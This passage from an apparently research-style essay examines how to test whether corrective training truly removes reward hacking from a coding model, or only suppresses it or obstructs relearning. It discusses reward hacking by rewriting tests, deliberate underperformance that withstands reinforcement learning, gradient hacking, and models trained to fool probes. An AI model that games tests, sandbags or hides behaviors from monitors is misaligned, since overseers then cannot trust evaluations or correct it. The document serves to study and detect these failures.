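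A slow return therefore multiplies the odds of removal relative to suppression by nine, but it doesn't change the odds of removal relative to obstruction.

How much this matters depends on how likely obstruction was beforehand. The table compares ordinary corrective training with a method that rewards a model for withstanding simulated relearning. The starting probabilities of obstruction are also illustrative.

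| State | Ordinary correction: before the test | After a slow return | Trained to resist: before the test | After a slow return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 65% | 17% | 20% | 3% |
| Obstruction | 5% | 12% | 50% | 61% |
| Removal | 30% | 71% | 30% | 36% |

Resistance to fine-tuning after ordinary correction is evidence that the behavior was removed, because it makes the main alternative, that the behavior was only suppressed, much less likely. But if the model was trained to resist fine-tuning, its resistance barely changes the probability of removal.

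The 0.1 chance of a slow return under suppression assumes a well-tuned relearning run. Rosati and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on the learning rate. They fine-tuned a model protected by TAR on hazardous biology, and at the lowest of five learning rates, 510 steps raised its accuracy only from 29.0% to 30.7%. At ten times that rate, about 66 steps raised it to 63.8%. A model treated with RMU, which was not designed to slow training, reached only 55.8% after 510 steps at the lowest rate but passed 60% within 40 steps at five times that rate. If careless tuning raises the chance of a slow return under suppression to 0.5, the probability of removal after ordinary correction falls from 71% to 42%, and suppression is again the most likely state.

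Relearning can also fail for reasons unrelated to learning rates. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists several that it calls boring. For example, the tester may have too few examples, or may ask the model to imitate human demonstrations when it does better with a strategy no human would use. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) adds that reasoning models develop their own styles of reasoning, and that fine-tuning on another model's demonstrations could disrupt them.

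The coding model took 2,000 steps to relearn what the reference learned in 400, so the figure of 0.9 for removal is probably too generous to the model's developer. Removal could still explain the result if the corrective training also made the model slower to learn, but the evidence for removal doesn't grow in proportion to the delay. A delay beyond the reference's 400 steps mostly suggests that something is wrong with the training.

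### A relearned behavior may be new

Unlike an adversarial example, which proves that an error exists, a successful relearning run may have taught the behavior instead of uncovering it. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations can give a model behavior it would not have produced on its own. But if a strong constraint keeps the model close to the original, reinforcement learning may only amplify what the model could already do.

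One reply is to fine-tune on data that could not have taught the behavior. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a model whose accuracy on hazardous biology questions had fallen from 64.4% to 29.9% after unlearning with RMU. Fine-tuning on ten examples from outside the hazardous material raised its accuracy to 61.6%. They also recovered the original accuracy without training, by altering the model's internal states as it ran. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, report that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance. On some questions, rephrasing or adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold.

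Łucki and colleagues accept that further training can always teach knowledge again, but they argue that disproportionately fast recovery suggests the knowledge was still there. Training on unrelated data strengthens this argument, because even a slow recovery would then be hard to explain as new learning. It also suits special-casing better than Deeb and Roger's method does, because it doesn't require dividing the behavior into independent facts.

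For facts, Deeb and Roger can even say exactly what removal would mean. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether an organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. An unlearning method $U$ has fully removed the answer if the weights it produces carry no information about it:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different. Special-casing has no answer to vary in this way. The nearest counterpart is to let $Y$ be whether the developer ever rewarded the trick, and to ask whether the corrected weights reveal it. That leads back to the never-trained reference.

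Another reply is to measure how much the model learned from the relearning data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning and that both can improve with more data, so accuracy and loss curves do not cleanly separate them. They propose to add up how much worse the model did on each new example, before training on it, than the final model does on unseen examples:

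$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $\theta^*$ is the final model, and the total can be expressed in bits. A low total means that the model learned little from the data, as one would expect if it already had the ability.

However, an obstacle to training would distort this measure. Suppose that each step uses one new example and that, until the trick returns, the model's loss on each example is 2 bits higher than the final model's. If the trick returns after 50 steps, the total difference is 100 bits. If an obstacle delays the same hidden trick for 2,000 steps, the total is 4,000 bits, and the model seems to have learned a great deal from the data. Donoway and colleagues note that their measure depends on the training algorithm. It can therefore help to distinguish suppression from removal,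 but not obstruction from removal.

### Enough training can teach almost anything

An attacker can alter an image only within a fixed distance of the original, such as 0.031. Whether any image within that distance fools the classifier does not depend on how long the attacker searches, so Athalye and colleagues give a defense no credit for making attacks take ten seconds instead of one.

Fine-tuning has no natural limit of this kind. A tester could cap the number of steps or the distance that the weights may move, but any cap would be a choice about resources, and a capable model can learn almost any behavior if the cap is high enough. The claim that a behavior "cannot come back" is therefore nearly always false if taken literally. To make a useful claim, a tester has to report how much training it takes to bring the behavior back to a given level, which training procedures were used, and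 how the results compare with those for a model that never had the behavior.

The comparison still partly holds despite the lack of a limit. An image attack that fails even without a limit is a warning sign of masking, and a similar check works for fine-tuning, where extreme resistance is more suspicious than moderate resistance. If a never-trained model learns to special-case within 400 steps and the corrected model cannot learn it in any number of steps, the developer should suspect that the training caused masking before concluding that the correction worked.

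Carlini and colleagues made a related point in the image literature: few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. Zloczower and colleagues treat the length of fine-tuning as the equivalent quantity and conclude that resistance at one training budget is not evidence of resistance at a larger one. This conclusion is a little too strong, since a model that has withstood 3,000 steps is surely more likely to withstand 4,000 than a model that gave way after 50. But withstanding 3,000 steps is not enough to justify a claim about training in general.

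### Ordinary correction is not designed to resist

The proportion of 2018 defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients, seven of nine, is not a good estimate for corrected language models. The designers of image defenses were trying to make attacks fail, and some deliberately chose operations without gradients. A developer who fine-tunes a model on honest solutions is trying to change what the model does, and no part of the loss depends on a later attempt at relearning. This difference is the best reason to give obstruction a low starting probability, like the 5% in the table.

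Theory also gives reasons to expect a low figure. Rosati and colleagues consider three ways to slow gradient descent: trapping it at a poor setting of the weights where every direction increases the loss, moving the starting point far from the solution, and sharpening the curvature of the loss. They reject the first because theory suggests that such traps are rare in deep networks and computationally hard to find, and some noisy training methods can escape them. They reject the second because pretrained weights are usually already close to a good solution for a new task. They therefore chose the third, and increased the curvature by rewriting the weight matrices directly. If traps for gradient descent are hard to create deliberately, a short corrective run is unlikely to produce one.

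The coding model learned to special-case during reinforcement learning, well after its original training, so corrective training may have less to undo and may also be more likely to remove the behavior. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning holds up better for information learned in a separate fine-tuning phase than for information learned in a model's original training.

Against this, masking in image classifiers was sometimes a side effect, as it was in the one-step adversarial training that Tramèr and colleagues studied.

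One-step adversarial training and TAR both relied on a training signal that improved when a particular search failed. Whether anything rewarded obstructing relearning therefore matters more than whether the developer intended it. Plain fine-tuning on honest solutions does not reward obstruction. But a developer who tries several corrective methods, adjusts each until relearning is slow, and keeps the one with the slowest relearning does reward it, even if each method is ordinary. In that case, the starting probability of obstruction should be well above 5%.

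This rule may have exceptions. Glarou and Jaggi did not simulate fine-tuning when they suppressed medical text during training, yet their largest model needed about twenty times as many tokens to relearn medicine as a model trained on filtered data. Nobody has shown how much of that delay was due to obstruction, but it is a reason not to rule out obstruction just because a method doesn't simulate fine-tuning.

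### Some resistance is genuine

The adversarial training of Madry and colleagues withstood attacks, so it would be a mistake to dismiss all resistance as masking. Doing so would also dismiss the language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, which resisted fine-tuning.

In both cases, there was reason to expect resistance before anyone measured it. Madry and colleagues trained their network on the results of a strong attack, so a low loss required it to classify difficult images correctly. The filtered models had never seen most of the relevant text. Such a reason raises the starting probability of removal. The likelihoods above show that this is necessary, because only other evidence can favor removal or obstruction when both predict the same slow return.

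For the coding model, it would help to know why the corrective training should have changed whatever produces special-casing, rather than just whether it shows up in the final code. Slow relearning can't be the reason, because it is the observation that needs explaining.

### When a high cost is enough

Obstruction may be enough for someone who releases a model's weights, as long as restoring dangerous knowledge costs more than a likely attacker can afford. Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety setting, where the aim is to prevent accidental misuse and strengthen existing safeguards, from a security setting with motivated attackers. The comparison with images is misleading here, because adding ten seconds to an attack on each image protects nobody, while needing an expensive dataset for a fine-tuning attack may deter people.

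Redwood Research's post also distinguishes between what people could do with a model by fine-tuning it or building tools around it and what the model itself might do if some input during deployment unlocks dangerous behavior. A developer may want to put a limit on either, but the post recommends different arguments for each, because the first depends on how the skill and labor of the developer's testers compare with those of the attackers.

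The amount of fine-tuning needed to relearn a behavior bears directly on the first of these and only indirectly on the second. The developer of the coding model is worried about the second, because an unusual programming task might bring out special-casing without any retraining. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that special-casing is gone. A model can be slow to fine-tune and still show a behavior when someone asks for it, as happened with the version of TAR without Random Mapping.

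### Could lasting obstruction arise by accident?

An argument about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, offers the developer some support. If a developer has questions with known answers, supervised fine-tuning on some of them should bring out what the model was holding back on the rest. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found this kind of training the most effective remedy when the training examples resembled the test. But a model might, in principle, interfere with its own training. *Gradient hacking* named this possibility and describes it as a model deliberately acting so that gradient descent updates it in a particular way. Nobody has a convincing example. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that researchers tried to construct one by hand and found neither a good example nor a proof that none can exist.

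*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, an online forum post, considers whether a model could protect itself from fine-tuning by looking at TAR, a defense that directly optimizes a model's weights to resist fine-tuning. TAR's designers control the whole process, including the data and the optimizer, yet several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo the protection. Either no weights with lasting resistance exist, or TAR cannot find them. A model trying to protect itself would have fewer options than the designers, because it could act only through its outputs and internal activations. The post concludes that the model should therefore also find lasting resistance hard to achieve.

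If optimizing for lasting resistance does not produce it, corrective training without that aim should produce it by accident even less often. The experiment by Sakamoto and colleagues supports this, since none of their training runs created nearly as large an obstacle as simple rescaling does. SpecDef also supports one of the post's two possibilities, at least for attackers who use ordinary fine-tuning. It suggests that highly resistant weights exist but that someone has to construct them, because gradient descent does not readily find them.

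The post acknowledges that its result is narrow. Current defenses may be poor, and researchers usually add them after the main training, while a scheming model might emerge earlier. The result also covers only supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, a model can't learn from actions it never tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform deliberately and found that they could withstand reinforcement learning meant to bring out their abilities, although supervised fine-tuning on harmless examples quickly recovered those abilities. A behavior's slow return under reinforcement learning alone is therefore especially weak evidence that it had been removed.

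The greater difficulty for the developer is that an obstacle does not have to last to mislead a test. In the earlier notation, $s$ is the training saved by what remains of the behavior and $o$ is the delay from any obstacle. The corrected model relearns faster than the reference, and so reveals that something remains, only if

$$o < s$$

A suppressed model can save at most the number of training steps that the reference, a never-trained model, needs. If the reference needs 10,000 steps to learn some body of knowledge and the suppressed model needs 50, the saving is 9,950 steps, and an obstacle that delays training by a few hundred would hardly disguise it. The forum post's argument is reassuring for such knowledge. But for special-casing, an obstacle of only 350 steps could hide the whole saving, and optimization in TAR produced delays of about that length, at least against the attacks its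 designers ran.

Fine-tuning for longer does not solve this. If the behavior is quick to learn, a short run may end before it overcomes whatever is blocking the behavior, and a long run would teach the behavior even to a model from which it had been removed.

The post's argument does raise doubt about the 2,000 steps. An obstacle must account for at least 1,600 of them, and if ordinary training rarely creates delays that long, the most likely explanation may be a badly chosen relearning procedure. A better procedure might restore special-casing much sooner.

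## Testing a claim that reward hacking has been removed

A tester can adapt a relearning search to the corrected model, much as attackers adapt their attacks to an image defense. For the coding model, the tester should ask how the corrective training could have slowed relearning. If the developer chose the method because relearning was slow afterward, the tester should vary everything the developer's relearning run kept fixed, including the learning rate, the optimizer, and the order and format of the examples. If the correction made some weight matrices much larger or smaller, the tester can rescale them before training. If the developer inserted a layer, the tester can try training without it.

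The tester should also try the search on a model that certainly still contains the trick. For example, they could use the model from the earlier correction method, since it special-cased again within 50 steps, and obstruct its fine-tuning with a rescaling like SpecDef's. If the search can't bring the trick back in that model, its failure on the model being tested is weak evidence that the trick was removed.

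The tester must also decide what counts as reward hacking. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles where it could cheat by changing the test code. Their monitor detected only one form of cheating, replacing the test with one that always passes. When they penalised this, the model stopped doing it but learned to delete a rule from the test instead, in about 26% of its attempts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar problem with a reward model, a network that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Its developers added about 15,000 pairs of answers aimed at known exploits to a training set of about 30,000. The model trained against this reward model still found ways to raise its score while the quality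 of its answers fell. The rate $h(\theta)$ should cover every trick the tasks allow, because a correction may replace special-casing with another trick.

### Five warning signs in relearning

The five signs of gradient masking in image classifiers all have counterparts in relearning, but the logic behind them is weaker. An image attacker who takes more steps can keep the best image found so far. Fine-tuning changes the model at every step, so a longer run is sure to do at least as well only if the tester keeps the best checkpoint:

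$$\max_{t \le T} h(\theta_t) \;\le\; \max_{t \le T'} h(\theta_t) \qquad \text{for } T \le T'$$

Even then, the longer run has to continue from where the shorter one ended. Many training schedules set the learning rate based on the planned length of the run, so the two runs may differ from the start.

**Short training restores more than long training.** Suppose 100 steps bring special-casing back to 40% of tasks, but 2,000 steps bring it back to only 5%. The special-casing was probably still in the weights, and the later steps ran into an obstacle or damaged the model. But recovery can also rise and fall in models without any obstacle. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and found that recovery sometimes peaked partway through. They therefore measured recovery at every step and reported the highest value.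 Taking the highest of many noisy measurements exaggerates recovery, so the tester has to measure the reference equally often.

**If prompting or repeated sampling brings out the trick when fine-tuning does not,** that is also evidence that the trick survived. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) gives an example from emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The language model GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, it gave misaligned answers only about 0.1% of the time. With a system prompt about coding, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. These rates are very low, and the effect appeared on only two of eight questions, but they show that the correction was incomplete.

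A model may hack simply because the prompt asks it to. Ward and colleagues told several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model to look for solutions that subverted the task. The original model hacked on roughly 30% of 99 tasks, and so did a version trained on data from which they had removed every hack. A 30% rate in a corrected model would therefore not show whether the hacking had been removed.

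Their own method directs what the model learns from detected hacks into a set of added neurons, which they delete after training. The resulting model never hacked, even with this prompt. That is a good result for a developer, but a never-trained model behaves differently, and Ward and colleagues note that a model that ignores such an instruction also fails to follow its user. They trained only one model with each method in this experiment.

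If prompting fails to elicit the reward hack, that is only weak evidence that the hack was removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026), unlearning sometimes damaged a model's performance on everything. In those cases, adversarial prompts and five worked examples recovered nothing, but fine-tuning restored the model.

If a fresh reference model reaches a special-casing rate of 90% and the corrected model never passes 20%, even after very long training on the same data, the corrected model is probably harder to train. The correction may have created an obstacle to relearning special-casing, or it may have damaged the model more generally. After many rounds of aggressive unlearning, some of the models that Xu and colleagues tested had lost both the forgotten material and their other abilities, and fine-tuning restored neither. The tester can check for general damage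 by teaching both models a harmless coding habit of similar difficulty, although an obstacle like SpecDef would also interfere with learning that habit.

When the tester uses reinforcement learning, the choice of tasks can also explain the shortfall. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small language models rewrite the tests that scored their code. On medium and hard problems, both models tried this at first but wrote tests that their own code failed. Between about steps 10 and 25 they turned to honest solutions, earned little reward, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time producing tests that always passed. On easier problems, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, solved enough honestly that it never went back. Corrective training on honest solutions might make the coding model a better programmer than the reference, in which case it would relearn special-casing more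 slowly in reinforcement learning simply because it could earn more reward without it.

**If unrelated fine-tuning or random weight changes brought the trick back**, that would be strong evidence that something of it had survived, as with the unlearned biology knowledge. Researchers use the term "benign relearning" for recovery through unrelated fine-tuning. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built BLUR, a benchmark for benign relearning that has fine-tuning data at three levels of relevance. For a model that has unlearned Harry Potter, the most relevant data describes the character, the next covers wizards and magic in general, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text.

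BLUR's original results suggested that fine-tuning on more relevant data restores more of the unlearned knowledge. Yoon and colleagues pointed out that the datasets differed in size, so a single pass through a larger one gave the model more training steps. When they gave each dataset the same number of steps and took the best result, most of the advantage of the more relevant data disappeared. For Harry Potter, the filler text restored about as much as the other two datasets.

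They then tested whether the form of the data matters more than its topic. They started with a model that had learned details about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test questions asked for those ten authors' full names. The first fine-tuning set had other questions about the same ten authors, and the second asked for the full names of different authors in nearly the same wording as the test questions. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the first set restored none of the names, but fine-tuning on the second restored them within a few updates.

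Their explanation is that unlearning had mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers and had affected the names much less. Training on the same wording restored it, and the names with it. When they rephrased the questions in varied ways before unlearning, training on the second set no longer restored the names. This could mean that the names were gone, or only that this training could no longer recover them.

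Training on unrelated data does not always restore what a model has forgotten so well. Xu and colleagues used a version of gradient ascent that penalizes changes to other behavior. At the highest learning rate they tried, it lowered a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the forgotten data from 78.9% to 66.2%. One pass through the forgotten data raised accuracy to about 77%. Equal amounts of unrelated data also raised it, but more slowly.

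For special-casing, the tester could train the model on tasks where returning stored answers is correct, such as writing a function that gives the number of days in a month. The correct code for these tasks looks like special-casing, so the training might still teach special-casing to a model that had never learned it. Ordinary training can also change the hack rate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports that reinforcement learning on coding tasks that nobody had made hackable raised one model's hack rate on a separate test from 23% to 30%, but lowered both models' rates on another benchmark. The reference model therefore needs the same unrelated training, or the same random changes to its weights, before the tester compares the two models.

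**More data or a higher learning rate does not help.** An obstacle like SpecDef would cause this, but it can also happen without one. A high enough learning rate ruins any model, and more examples add little if they resemble those the model has already seen.

Yoon and colleagues found a related pattern in models that nobody had made hard to fine-tune. Training a small set of added weights restored forgotten names faster and more fully than training all the weights, although training all the weights could in principle reach the same result. This pattern is therefore a reason to keep searching, but it doesn't prove that an obstacle exists.

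Flaws in the relearning data may also make the test misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior at first seemed enough to erase emergent misalignment. The researchers traced much of this effect to differences in response length. After matching the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that the corrected model needs 4,000 examples to relearn special-casing under a standard recipe. The tester tries forty recipes, and the best needs only 150 examples. The reference model, which was never trained to special-case, needs 2,500 under its own best recipe after an equally thorough search. A recipe counts only if the model can still write working code after learning to special-case.

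The comparison that matters is between the lowest costs found for each model:

$$\rho = \frac{\min_A C_A(\theta_{\text{ref}})}{\min_A C_A(\theta)} = \frac{2{,}500}{150} \approx 17$$

If the trick had been removed, the ratio should be near 1. A ratio of 17 means the corrected model needs far less data than the reference, so some of the trick almost certainly survived. If the developer had used the standard recipe's 4,000 examples as the denominator, the ratio would have been about 0.6, and the developer would have seen no sign of the trick.

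To find out why the standard recipe was slow, the tester also has to run it on the reference. Suppose the reference needs 2,800 examples. The corrected model needs more than that even though it retains part of the trick, so something about it makes this kind of training harder (obstruction). The table gives cases with different figures.

| Case | Corrected, standard recipe | Corrected, best recipe | Reference, standard recipe | Reference, best recipe | Reading |
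|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4,000 | 150 | 2,800 | 2,500 | Obstruction |
| The standard recipe is poor | 4,000 | 150 | 9,000 | 2,500 | Suppression |
| The new recipe teaches any model quickly | 4,000 | 150 | 2,800 | 160 | No sign that the trick survived |
| The search finds only a small improvement | 4,000 | 2,400 | 2,800 | 2,500 | Consistent with removal |
| The search finds no improvement | 4,000 | 4,000 | 2,800 | 2,500 | Obstacle or damage, with removal undecided |

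If the reference model needs only 160 examples, the corrected model's 150 shows little, because the two numbers are so close. The tester therefore has to try the fine-tuning recipe that worked best on the corrected model on the reference model too, as well as searching separately for the recipe that works best on the reference model.

The best of forty recipes may have succeeded partly by chance, so the tester should repeat it with new random seeds and new examples. If five reference models need between 1,900 and 3,100 examples, a corrected model that needs 2,400 is unremarkable, but one that needs 150 is far outside the range.

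A result of 2,400 still doesn't prove removal, because a surviving trick could speed up relearning while an obstacle slowed it by the same amount. The tester might then look inside the model, but that evidence is also hard to interpret. Wu and Tang found a direction in their models' internal states that corresponds to taking shortcuts. It distinguished hacking from other attempts about 97% of the time, while directions for unrelated properties such as wordiness did little better than chance. But the direction was almost the same before any of this reinforcement learning (a cosine similarity of at least 0.99), so finding it in the corrected model would not show that the trick had survived.

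Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, describe another way to misread such evidence. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect whether the model had memorized a text. When they trained the model to hide this from the probe, the probe's accuracy sometimes fell below chance. A probe that is nearly always wrong still detects memorization, because reversing its answers makes them nearly always right. Reporting its low accuracy as successful erasure would therefore be a mistake.

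### What researchers have measured so far

Researchers have seldom measured how reward hacking returns after corrective training, and the closest results concern emergent misalignment. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained models on one behavior, then on its opposite, then on the first again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the behavior came back in the third. After realignment, a few steps of harmful fine-tuning fully restored emergent misalignment. Realignment had therefore only suppressed it, which supports giving obstruction a low starting probability after ordinary correction.

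*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) examines how further training on harmless data affects a corrected model. In one experiment, gradient ascent made the model's answers incoherent, so a low rate of misbehavior at that point was weak evidence that the misbehavior had been removed. Further training restored the model's abilities, and the misbehavior kept increasing throughout.

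Other experiments examine how to prevent a behavior. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized certain internal features while a model trained on harmful data. This prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but it emerged when training continued, perhaps through features the penalty did not cover. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), removing one direction from a model's internal states during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. The coding model had already learned its reward hack when the developer intervened, so methods that work well as prevention may work less well on it.

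Some studies deal with reward hacking itself but measure how well a method corrects it. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, replacing 151 of the hacking demonstrations with honest answers lowered the model's hacking score by 21.0 points, though the score was still about twice the original model's. Deleting those demonstrations instead made almost no difference. *MONA* (2025) started with an agent that always hacked and trained it to do the intended task. This took about as many steps as teaching the task from scratch. Neither result shows how quickly the hacking would return.

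None of these experiments tests whether reward hacking was obstructed. That would require a reference model that was never trained to hack, and an equally thorough search on both models for fine-tuning recipes that quickly teach hacking. This seems feasible, because researchers who teach a model to hack usually still have the earlier version. They would need to give that version the same corrective training, so that the two models differed only in whether they had learned to hack.

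### What to report

A developer who claims that reward hacking is gone should publish enough for someone else to check the comparison:

- All the relearning recipes that the tester tried, including the failures, with their data, optimizers, learning rates and random seeds.
- The number of runs and the amount of computing time spent on tuning recipes for the corrected model and for the reference.
- The full curve of the hack rate during each run. A single relearning cost can conceal an early peak or a long plateau.
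- Each model's general ability before relearning and when the trick returns, and how quickly it learns a harmless skill.
- How the developer chose the corrective method, especially whether slow relearning played any part in the choice.

Using the figures in the fourth row of the table, the developer could write: "We tried forty recipes on each model. The corrected model needed at least 2,400 examples to relearn special-casing, and the reference needed at least 2,500." This is a weaker claim than removal, but another tester could refute it by finding one recipe that needs fewer examples.
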